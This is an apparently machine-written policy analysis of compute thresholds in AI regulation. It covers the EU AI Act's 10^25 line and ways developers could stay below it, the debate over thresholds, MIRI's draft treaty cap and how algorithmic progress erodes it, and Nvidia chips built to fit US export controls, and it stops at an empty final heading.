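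There are sensible reasons to leave out the parent's compute. One parent can teach a hundred small models, and counting all of its training compute toward each of them would make them all look like frontier models. A developer that trains a model using another company's model may also not know how much compute went into that parent. If the parent's developer sells access to it, the parent is subject to the rules in its own right. It is less clear whether the rules cover a parent that its developer keeps in-house. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if the developer uses it internally for processes that are "essential" to a product or service for others. A parent that exists to train the company's commercial models could well meet that description, but the guidelines do not discuss this example.

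A developer can't lower its total by hiring a contractor for the last stage of training, because the Commission counts everything that a provider does, or that others do on its behalf, as part of the same model. But two independent companies can together exceed the line without either being presumed to have a model with systemic risk. If one trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and the other adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25, but the first company stayed below the line and the second used less than a third of the original model's compute. A single hand-over can add at most a third in this way. If the second company used slightly more compute, it would become a provider and would probably have to include the earlier training in its own total.

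Experiments can also lower the total. A developer might spend 2 × 10^25 operations looking for a better training method and then need only 8 × 10^24 for the final run, which is the only part that counts. This seems right if the aim is to describe the model, because a rival that read about the method could build the same model without the experiments. However, it means that a rich company can lower its total by funding research. The line between experiments and compute that counts is also unclear in places. Samples that a developer discards while producing useful synthetic data count, but a synthetic-data experiment that fails altogether does not, and the developer decides how to describe a disappointing batch.

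These calculations show only what the guidelines permit. Developers are documented to distil models (DeepSeek published several small models distilled from R1 in January 2025) and to look for methods that need less compute, but it is conjecture that any of them has done so to stay below the European line. They would want to train cheaply even without regulation, and the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. A low total is therefore weak evidence of evasion. To confirm a case, an investigator would need something like internal records showing that a developer changed its plans because of the 10^25 figure.

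Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and protecting employees who report violations. The first check would flag honest developers with good methods as well as dishonest ones. It might still be useful, since the Commission may want to designate a surprisingly capable model below the line anyway. They also suggest asking cloud companies for records of large training runs, but it is unclear whether the Act gives the Commission the authority to demand them.

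### The dispute between Hooker and her critics

The best-known case against compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* by Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Hooker (2024) argues that thresholds as governments have written them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

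Much of her evidence consists of small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, she found that more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. She puts this down to cleaner data, better training methods and improvements made after the main training run, none of which needs much extra compute.

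These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they appear, because they compare only parameters, and training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as the Llama model, but its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, against about 15 trillion for Llama, so it used only about five times as much compute. Falcon still supports Hooker's point, because it performed worse despite using more compute, but a fivefold gap is much easier to explain than a 22-fold one. All four models are also far below the 10^25 threshold, so they provide little evidence about the most powerful systems.

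Hooker also argues that to put a line in the right place, a regulator would have to know which dangerous abilities appear at which scale, and researchers have a poor record of predicting this. She found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Some harms that grow with scale, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised personal data, already occur in models far below both lines. A line that is too high becomes "decorative", and one that is too low gives regulators too many models to examine.

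Hooker also warns, citing Goodhart's law, that developers would game a fixed compute threshold by exploiting gaps in the laws, which in 2024 did not say in enough detail which operations to count.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misunderstands the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. A threshold is a first filter, which only has to identify models for regulators to examine, early and at low cost, and they think no other available number does this as well. Because compute costs money, a threshold also exempts most small developers. They argue that other laws should partly deal with dangerous models below the threshold.

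The European procedure supports part of this reply. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the line, so the number alone does not determine which models are covered. Heim and Koessler consider the Act mostly consistent with their advice. But a model that crosses the line immediately faces testing, risk reduction and security requirements, not just closer scrutiny, and the provider must keep meeting them even while it disputes the classification. The more a filter requires of providers, the more it matters whether the number is right, and Hooker is persuasive on that question. Heim and Koessler accept that it is very uncertain where a line should go.

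The two sides are partly discussing different things when they discuss gaming. Heim and Koessler's point that cutting compute weakens the model holds for one developer using the same methods at one time. A developer could still lower the count through distillation, by leaving out the compute used to train the parent model. Methods can also differ between developers and change over the years, which is Hooker's main concern.

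The Commission's guidelines have since settled many of the counting questions that Hooker complained were unanswered. Developers now have less room to manipulate their counts, though no less incentive. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition of "cumulative compute" encourages designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose, so the definition may need constant reassessment. They also concede that pre-training compute is now less closely linked to capability, partly because models can perform better by computing for longer when they answer.

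Hooker would keep thresholds but replace the fixed number with one that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, and replace compute alone with an index of several measures. The index would help with models that are more capable than their compute suggests, but much of it would not be available before training, when Heim and Koessler want the filter to apply. A percentile threshold also depends on how many small models are released. A rule that covers the top 5% of 200 models covers ten, but if hobbyists release another 200 small ones, it covers 20, although the models at the top have not changed. Erben and colleagues suggest a more stable threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

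The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) has a different objection, that one-dimensional thresholds depart significantly from the Act's original definition of AI systems, which was meant to be neutral between technologies. Lawmakers added the compute thresholds when ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. An index like Hooker's would meet this objection better than a new compute threshold would.

### Whether to move the line

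Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can change it by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that does not require lawmakers to reopen the Act. This procedure is faster than California's.

The Commission has not yet used its power to change the threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans that September. France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Early in 2026, an internal list of the Commission's priorities leaked to MLex, and the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) includes a review of the compute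 threshold among them. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, still has 10^25, six days before the power to impose fines took effect.

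Erben and colleagues recommend raising the line to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They think 10^25 catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the Commission would do better to study the 10 to 20 most advanced models thoroughly. They also point out that the right level for the line depends on its purpose. It should rise as the largest training runs grow if the purpose is to see what is coming at the frontier, but fall as algorithms improve if the purpose is to catch every model with a given level of ability.

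Their recommendation assumes that the most advanced models are also trained with the most compute. McCandlish's statement casts doubt on this. If he is right, a European line at 10^26 would have missed most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier. The Commission could still have designated them one by one under Annex XIII. But according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the internal document that set the year's priorities moved further work on the designation criteria down the list.

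## Caps on training compute while algorithms improve

The Californian and European thresholds let developers train models of any size if they accept certain duties, whereas a compute cap would forbid training runs above a set limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs beyond a critical threshold by controlling the chips and data centres they need. Under a cap, no later test can correct for a badly chosen limit, so safety depends on what developers can build below it. Each year they can build more capable models below the same limit, because they keep finding ways to use compute more efficiently.

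### A draft treaty and its limits

One detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It sorts training runs by size:

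| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Less than 10^22 operations | No oversight |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same figures. The cap of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would have exceeded it, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24. People could keep running those models, many of which anyone can download, which is why further training has a separate limit.

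MIRI estimates that a training run at the cap would cost about a million dollars. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

The limits are low because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI's researchers would rather limit capability directly, but a developer can measure that only after training, when it may be too late. They accept that their cap is a gamble, since it would fail immediately if the methods available when the treaty takes effect could already produce a superintelligence using 10^24 operations.

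The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think a cap would not last without these restrictions. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year, so inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep the same assurance. Sudden advances could do more damage to a cap because they come without warning. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2. Approaches to AI outside current machine learning might need far less compute from the start.

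The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose systems more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on training methods that spread a run over many small clusters. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

Restrictions on algorithm research are much harder to police than a cap on training compute. A frontier training run needs thousands of expensive chips in one place, while a few researchers with ordinary computers may be able to develop a better algorithm. Scher and colleagues concede this for work on alternatives to machine learning. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside risky organisations, and they take some comfort from their estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. MIRI chose to cap compute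 because inspectors can count it, but the cap remains effective only if algorithm research, which they cannot count, is also controlled.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Suppose that each year developers need g times less compute to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes F operations today will take F/g after one year and F/g^t after t years. A cap of C operations will then allow any model that would have needed

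C × g^t

operations when the cap began. This product is the cap's effective compute, measured by the methods of the starting year. The time it takes to grow tenfold is ln 10 / ln g, or about 2.1 years if g is 3 and 1.3 years if g is 6. For a cap of 10^24 operations:

| Yearly gain (g) | Time to loosen tenfold | Effective size after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
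| 6 | 1.3 years | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 20 | 9 months | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^27 |

If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a developer who obeys the cap could after 2.6 years build a model that would have taken 10^26 operations at the start. The cap would also loosen before the treaty took effect. MIRI imagines that happening one or two years after its researchers proposed the agreement, and by then a threefold gain each year would have made the limit three to nine times looser than when it was proposed.

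The same arithmetic applies to the clusters that inspectors have to watch. If g is 3, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the threshold would reach ordinary home computers one or two years later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

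### How far the estimates disagree

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, which looked only at pre-training. Anson Ho, who led that work, has since produced a higher estimate with a different method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on one scale of ability. They then assumed that a model's ability A depends on its training compute F like this:

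A = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same A with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama. The models in each generation share a recipe but differ in size, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach the same A fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

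That number depends heavily on k, the yearly gain. The first two Llama generations give gains of about fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Their full range for k is 1 to 50. A cap would not loosen at all if k were 1, and would loosen tenfold in seven months if k were 50. For the models with the best methods for their time, rather than the most capable ones, they found a ninefold gain, with a range of 3 to 40.

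MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports still faster progress. For each level of ability, it fits a trend over time to the models that reached that level with the least compute so far. In the median trend for 2023 to 2025, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, and in a weighted average it falls about 60-fold. The author expects a fall of roughly 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

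Each of these lines is based on a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from Epoch AI, where Ho works, gives an example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of about 244 million times (5^12) in a year. The post's best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and it says this guess might change from one day to the next. Developers also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

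Another reason not to put the highest figures straight into the formula is that they describe catch-up, in which developers use less compute to reach a level that somebody has already reached with more. Part of catch-up comes from distillation, which, as Epoch AI notes, lets a developer match the best existing model with less compute but not surpass it, so this source of progress would eventually run out if nobody could train a larger model. Under MIRI's cap, developers could still distill small models from larger ones that predate the treaty. Catch-up rates therefore seem a fair guide to how soon developers could match today's best models under the cap, but a poor guide to how soon they could surpass them.

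Even if algorithmic efficiency only doubles each year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, a fixed cap on training compute would loosen tenfold in 3.3 years, and treaties usually last longer than that.

### Reasoning training

The drift formula treats all training operations alike, but some now add far more ability than others. Post-training follows pre-training, and since 2024 it has often included reasoning training, in which the model learns to work through hard problems at length before it answers.

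Epoch AI, in an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy staff, compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 50% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark called MATH. The reasoning model o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77% and 95% at its high setting. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Epoch AI thinks that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o or said how much compute it used. The gain did not come from training alone, because o1 also took longer over each answer.

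Adding 10% to a model's training compute barely changes the total, so a cap on the total would do little to prevent it. The separate limit on further training in MIRI's draft would be more effective. Ten per cent of DeepSeek-V3's compute is about 3.3 × 10^23 operations, more than three times what the draft would allow in a single run. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is about 0.25% of the original compute. Smaller amounts of further training might still improve a model considerably. Nobody has published a reliable account of how ability grows with this kind of training, so that possibility can't be ruled out.

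Developers can also reduce pre-training, which uses most of the compute, and expand post-training, where compute is more productive. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely did this by putting more post-training into a smaller model. GPT-5 became the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, each earlier generation was about a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the pattern.

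GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, although it used less training compute. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 at its high setting scores 2.65, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. A cap set between the two models' training compute totals would have banned GPT-4.5 and permitted GPT-5.

OpenAI publishes neither total, so this comparison rests on outside estimates. GPT-5's lower training compute may also be temporary, as Epoch AI's analysis predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more again. But Sam McCandlish has stated that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, stayed below 10^26 operations, which suggests that GPT-5 was not an exception. Epoch AI also observes that AI systems improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

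### Inference compute

A model can become more capable without further training, and a count of its training compute does not reflect those gains. It can do better on a hard problem if it computes for longer before answering, and better still if it can search the web or run code. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's Claude Code, which makes a general model a much stronger programmer by connecting it to tools, and OpenAI's o3, which performs significantly better with tools than without.

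DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to produce a token, at two operations per active parameter, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 7.4 × 10^13. If the operator lets the model write 100,000 tokens of reasoning first, the answer takes roughly a hundred times as many operations, but the training total that a cap counts stays at 3.3 × 10^24.

Scher and colleagues leave inference uncapped so that people keep the benefit of existing models, and because inspectors can detect the training of a new model more easily than the dangerous use of an old one. With the methods of 2025, for instance, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing inference.

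Capping training but not inference is reasonable only if the existing models are safe to run for as long and in as many copies as anyone likes. Scher and colleagues thought they were in August 2025, when no model seemed able to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. They also write that once a model can cause a catastrophe through inference, or automate much of AI research, governments will have to control both training and inference. A cap on training alone therefore becomes less effective the longer a treaty is delayed.

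### Effective compute as a repair

An obvious fix is to cap effective compute instead of raw operations. If better methods make training four times as efficient, a run of 2 × 10^24 operations counts as 8 × 10^24, so the limit no longer loosens as methods improve.

AI companies tried using effective compute in their own safety policies to decide when to test models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, called for new tests of dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests at every twofold increase that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aimed for every sixfold increase in May 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month interval to catch improvements from fine-tuning. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 instead listed cases that called for testing, including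 every frontier model the company planned to release and significant changes in how it deployed an existing one.

To measure effective compute, a developer can train one series of models with an old recipe and another with a new one, plot ability against compute for each, and see how much more compute the old recipe needs to match the new. If the two curves are parallel, the gain is the same at every size, but they may not be parallel. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared a modern transformer with an older design, the LSTM, and found the transformer 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer who measured the gain on small models would have badly underestimated it for large ones.

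The answer also depends on the test, since two models can rank differently on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and lower on one involving images. Gains from post-training are even harder to estimate. The main yearly estimate that Epoch AI could find was a threefold gain, which came from a policy where Anthropic called the figure informal and gave no reasoning for it.

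A company that uses effective compute to schedule its tests can tolerate errors in estimates of algorithmic efficiency, because they usually just make a test too early or somewhat too late. In a treaty that caps effective compute, the same errors would determine which training runs are legal. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^23 operations two years after a cap of 10^24 took effect. If efficiency has grown threefold a year, the run's effective compute is 9 × 10^23, and it is allowed. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year, the run's effective compute is 3.6 × 10^24, and it is banned. Both rates are within the range of published estimates, and the developer would have most of the data needed to choose between them. Raw operations appeal to treaty writers because an inspector can check them without trusting the developer or agreeing with it about algorithms, and a cap on effective compute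 would lose much of that advantage.

### What a cap would still do

Defenders of caps can accept that better algorithms would still drive some progress. Ho and colleagues found that ability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3 with training compute held fixed. On those figures, a cap at the current frontier would cut the pace of progress nearly in half. The uncertainty is again wide. Their range for fixed compute is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so a cap might remove most of the progress or hardly any.

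A cap below the frontier would also set developers back initially. Suppose the largest training runs had reached 10^26 operations and a treaty cut them to 10^24. Developers would need 4.2 years to make up the difference if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or 2.6 years if it grew sixfold each year. People who want time to work on safety could find that delay valuable, even though existing models would remain available.

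A cap on training compute might also slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports, based on media accounts, that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, not for final training runs or for serving users. Many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5. If a cap kept researchers from running large experiments, they would have trouble telling which ideas to keep.

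However, a cap on each run does not limit the number of runs. The chips for one run of 10^26 operations could instead carry out a hundred runs of 10^24, which a developer might use to search for better methods. A cap alone could therefore push compute towards research that makes the cap less effective. MIRI's draft addresses this by requiring approval and known methods for every run above 10^22, which is another reason its research restrictions are hard to separate from its cap.

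The transformer experiment supports a better argument for caps. If new methods improve efficiency mainly at large scale, part of the apparent yearly progress in algorithms came from growing training runs and would stop when they stopped growing. By this estimate, efficiency improved by only about 2.2 times a year at 10^23 operations, so it would take 2.9 years before a capped training run could match one that had used ten times as much compute. The evidence is thin because the researchers trained nothing larger than 10^18 operations and extrapolated the rest. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the progress came from better training data, which a cap on operations would not limit, though the draft counts the selection and generation of data among the methods it controls.

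Governments can also lower a limit as algorithms improve. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would see the code and data of every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, which should show them how fast methods were improving. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds at once if delay would endanger security. This is far quicker than California's procedure, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

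Lowering the cap works only for a limited time. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to about 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two to hold effective compute steady. Midway through the third year it would fall below 10^22, the level MIRI chose so that the treaty wouldn't cover hobbyists and ordinary users. With a threefold yearly gain, this would take a little over four years. Epoch AI says regular updates can deal with steady progress in pre-training but probably not with new uses of compute that affect models' abilities in ways researchers don't yet understand.

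Algorithmic progress also complicates how such a treaty should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends keeping the limits for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for safely resuming AI development. If that period lasted five years and training efficiency tripled every year, an unadjusted cap would allow 243 times as much effective compute by the time those conditions took effect.

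## Chips designed to fit US export limits

American export controls on AI chips provide the best-documented case of a company designing products to fit a limit on computing. The United States adopted these controls for national security, mainly to slow China's military modernisation, and not to make AI models safer. They limit hardware performance, such as how fast a chip can calculate or exchange data, rather than the total compute used to train a model. A developer with slower chips can still reach any given total by using enough of them or running them for long enough.

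### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, set the first limits in October 2022. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions together:

- it could exchange data with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more
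- its processing performance was 4,800 or more.

Processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The multiplication keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its link to other chips runs at 600 GB/s. The A100 met both conditions, so BIS would normally refuse a licence for it.

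Because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by reducing either figure. It left the arithmetic alone and slowed the link. The A800, which Nvidia was offering by November 2022, was an A100 with the link cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, or by a third. The H800 was a version of the newer H100 with the link cut from 900 to 400 GB/s, or by 56%. (The H800 also lost most of its speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.)

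A slower link between chips hampers training. Developers spread a large model over many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results and may sit idle while they wait. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers avoided splitting individual calculations across chips, the arrangement that depends most on a fast link. This took skill, so the slower link did make training harder, but it did not stop DeepSeek from training a strong model. A model small enough to run on one chip does not need the link.

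### The 2023 rules and the H20

A year after the first rule, BIS had concluded that some chips outside it offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). It stopped using link speed to identify restricted chips, so slowing the link no longer kept a chip outside the rule. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), calculated in much the same way as the 2022 figure. BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS's press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* describes the density limit as a way "to preempt future workarounds".

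BIS was concerned that buyers could match a restricted chip by buying many small ones, each below the performance limit. A density limit makes this expensive because a permitted chip has to spread its arithmetic over a large area of silicon.

For chips sold for data centres, the rule created two classes:

| Class | A chip belongs to it if | What the exporter to China had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | TPP is at least 4,800, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 | Apply for a licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
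| Somewhat less powerful | TPP is from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence |

The A800 and H800 both fell into the first class. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, fell into neither, apparently by design. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,368, which is 1.3% below 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have put it in the second class at that level of performance.

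The following comparison uses Nvidia's specifications for the server versions of the chips. TPP and density are calculated from them.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link to other chips | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
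| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |

For the H20, Nvidia cut processing performance to about 15% of the H100's but kept the full 900 GB/s link, since BIS no longer counted link speed. The H20 also has more memory than the original H100 (96 gigabytes against 80), and the memory is faster.

Fast memory is especially useful for inference. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. To produce a token, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory, which takes an H20 at least 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 about 21. The arithmetic for that token takes the H20 only about half a millisecond. The H20 could therefore serve a single user slightly faster than the H100, even though it was designed to be much weaker. It loses this advantage when an operator serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them and arithmetic becomes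 the bottleneck. On these figures, that happens at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100.

Pre-training relies much more on arithmetic, so a developer would need between six and seven H20s to match one H100 for that work. The 2023 rule therefore made each permitted chip far less useful for training than the 2022 rule had. It was much less effective at limiting inference, which was becoming a larger source of capability. The H20's fast memory also helps with reasoning training, because the model generates many long answers during the process.

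In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. This was again a response that changed the measure, this time to include the features Nvidia had kept. The government let H20 sales resume that summer.

### The position in 2026

In January 2026 the government relaxed the limits on arithmetic considerably. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider applications to export a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200, with the same TPP as the H100 and a memory speed of 4,800 GB/s, qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and qualifies narrowly, which suggests that officials set the TPP limit to fit existing products.

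The conditions make it difficult for a company to design a new chip to this limit. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter must explain any change to its specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. A company may ship to China no more than half the volume of a product that it has shipped to American customers. This cap is itself a loose volume measure, because the permitted number of chips grows with US sales, regardless of what Chinese developers could do with them.

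These limits did not restrict the chips that Chinese companies could rent. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared able to rent time on them in other countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, which seems to have surprised many of the companies involved.

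A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that share computing resources or workloads count together, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large training run between them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exporters now need licences for several more destinations, including the four South-East Asian countries, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions.

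Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run of 3.3 × 10^24 operations in a little over four months. In a year they could perform about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold for systemic risk. The rule limits how much computing power a company can rent at one time, but the company can still perform more total computation by renting for longer.

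For now, Nvidia sells less to China than the rules allow. On 17 November it announced it had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips there, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company did not explain why.

### Whether the controls held Chinese developers back

The controls had some effect despite the A800, H800 and H20. Some of the best evidence comes from remarks that DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, made to investors, which leaked in July 2026. He repeatedly said that a lack of chips was what held China back. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that he wanted 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000, or 8%. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Liang may have exaggerated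 the shortage to excuse slow progress, but he was not speaking to an American audience and had no obvious reason to flatter American policy.

Martin Lau, president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Demand for older chips also suggests a setback. A congressional report described in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) found that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties. By May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter.

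These figures reflect more than the performance limits. Liang's immediate problem was Huawei's limited manufacturing capacity, which the United States restricts through separate controls on chipmaking equipment. Beijing also keeps some American chips out to encourage companies to buy Chinese ones. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

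Good Chinese models are not clear evidence that the limits failed, either, because their developers may have used banned chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips that it either smuggled in or used remotely in Thailand. The Indian Express also mentions a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had used Blackwell chips. If these claims are right, enforcement is a serious problem, but the models are weak evidence of what a developer can do with permitted chips. Companies would also have little reason to smuggle chips, or rent them abroad, if the ones they could lawfully buy at home were good enough.

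The evidence best supports the view that the controls as a whole made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers. The performance limits' share of that effect is much less certain, and the H800 suggests it was not very large in the first year.

### What carries over to thresholds on models

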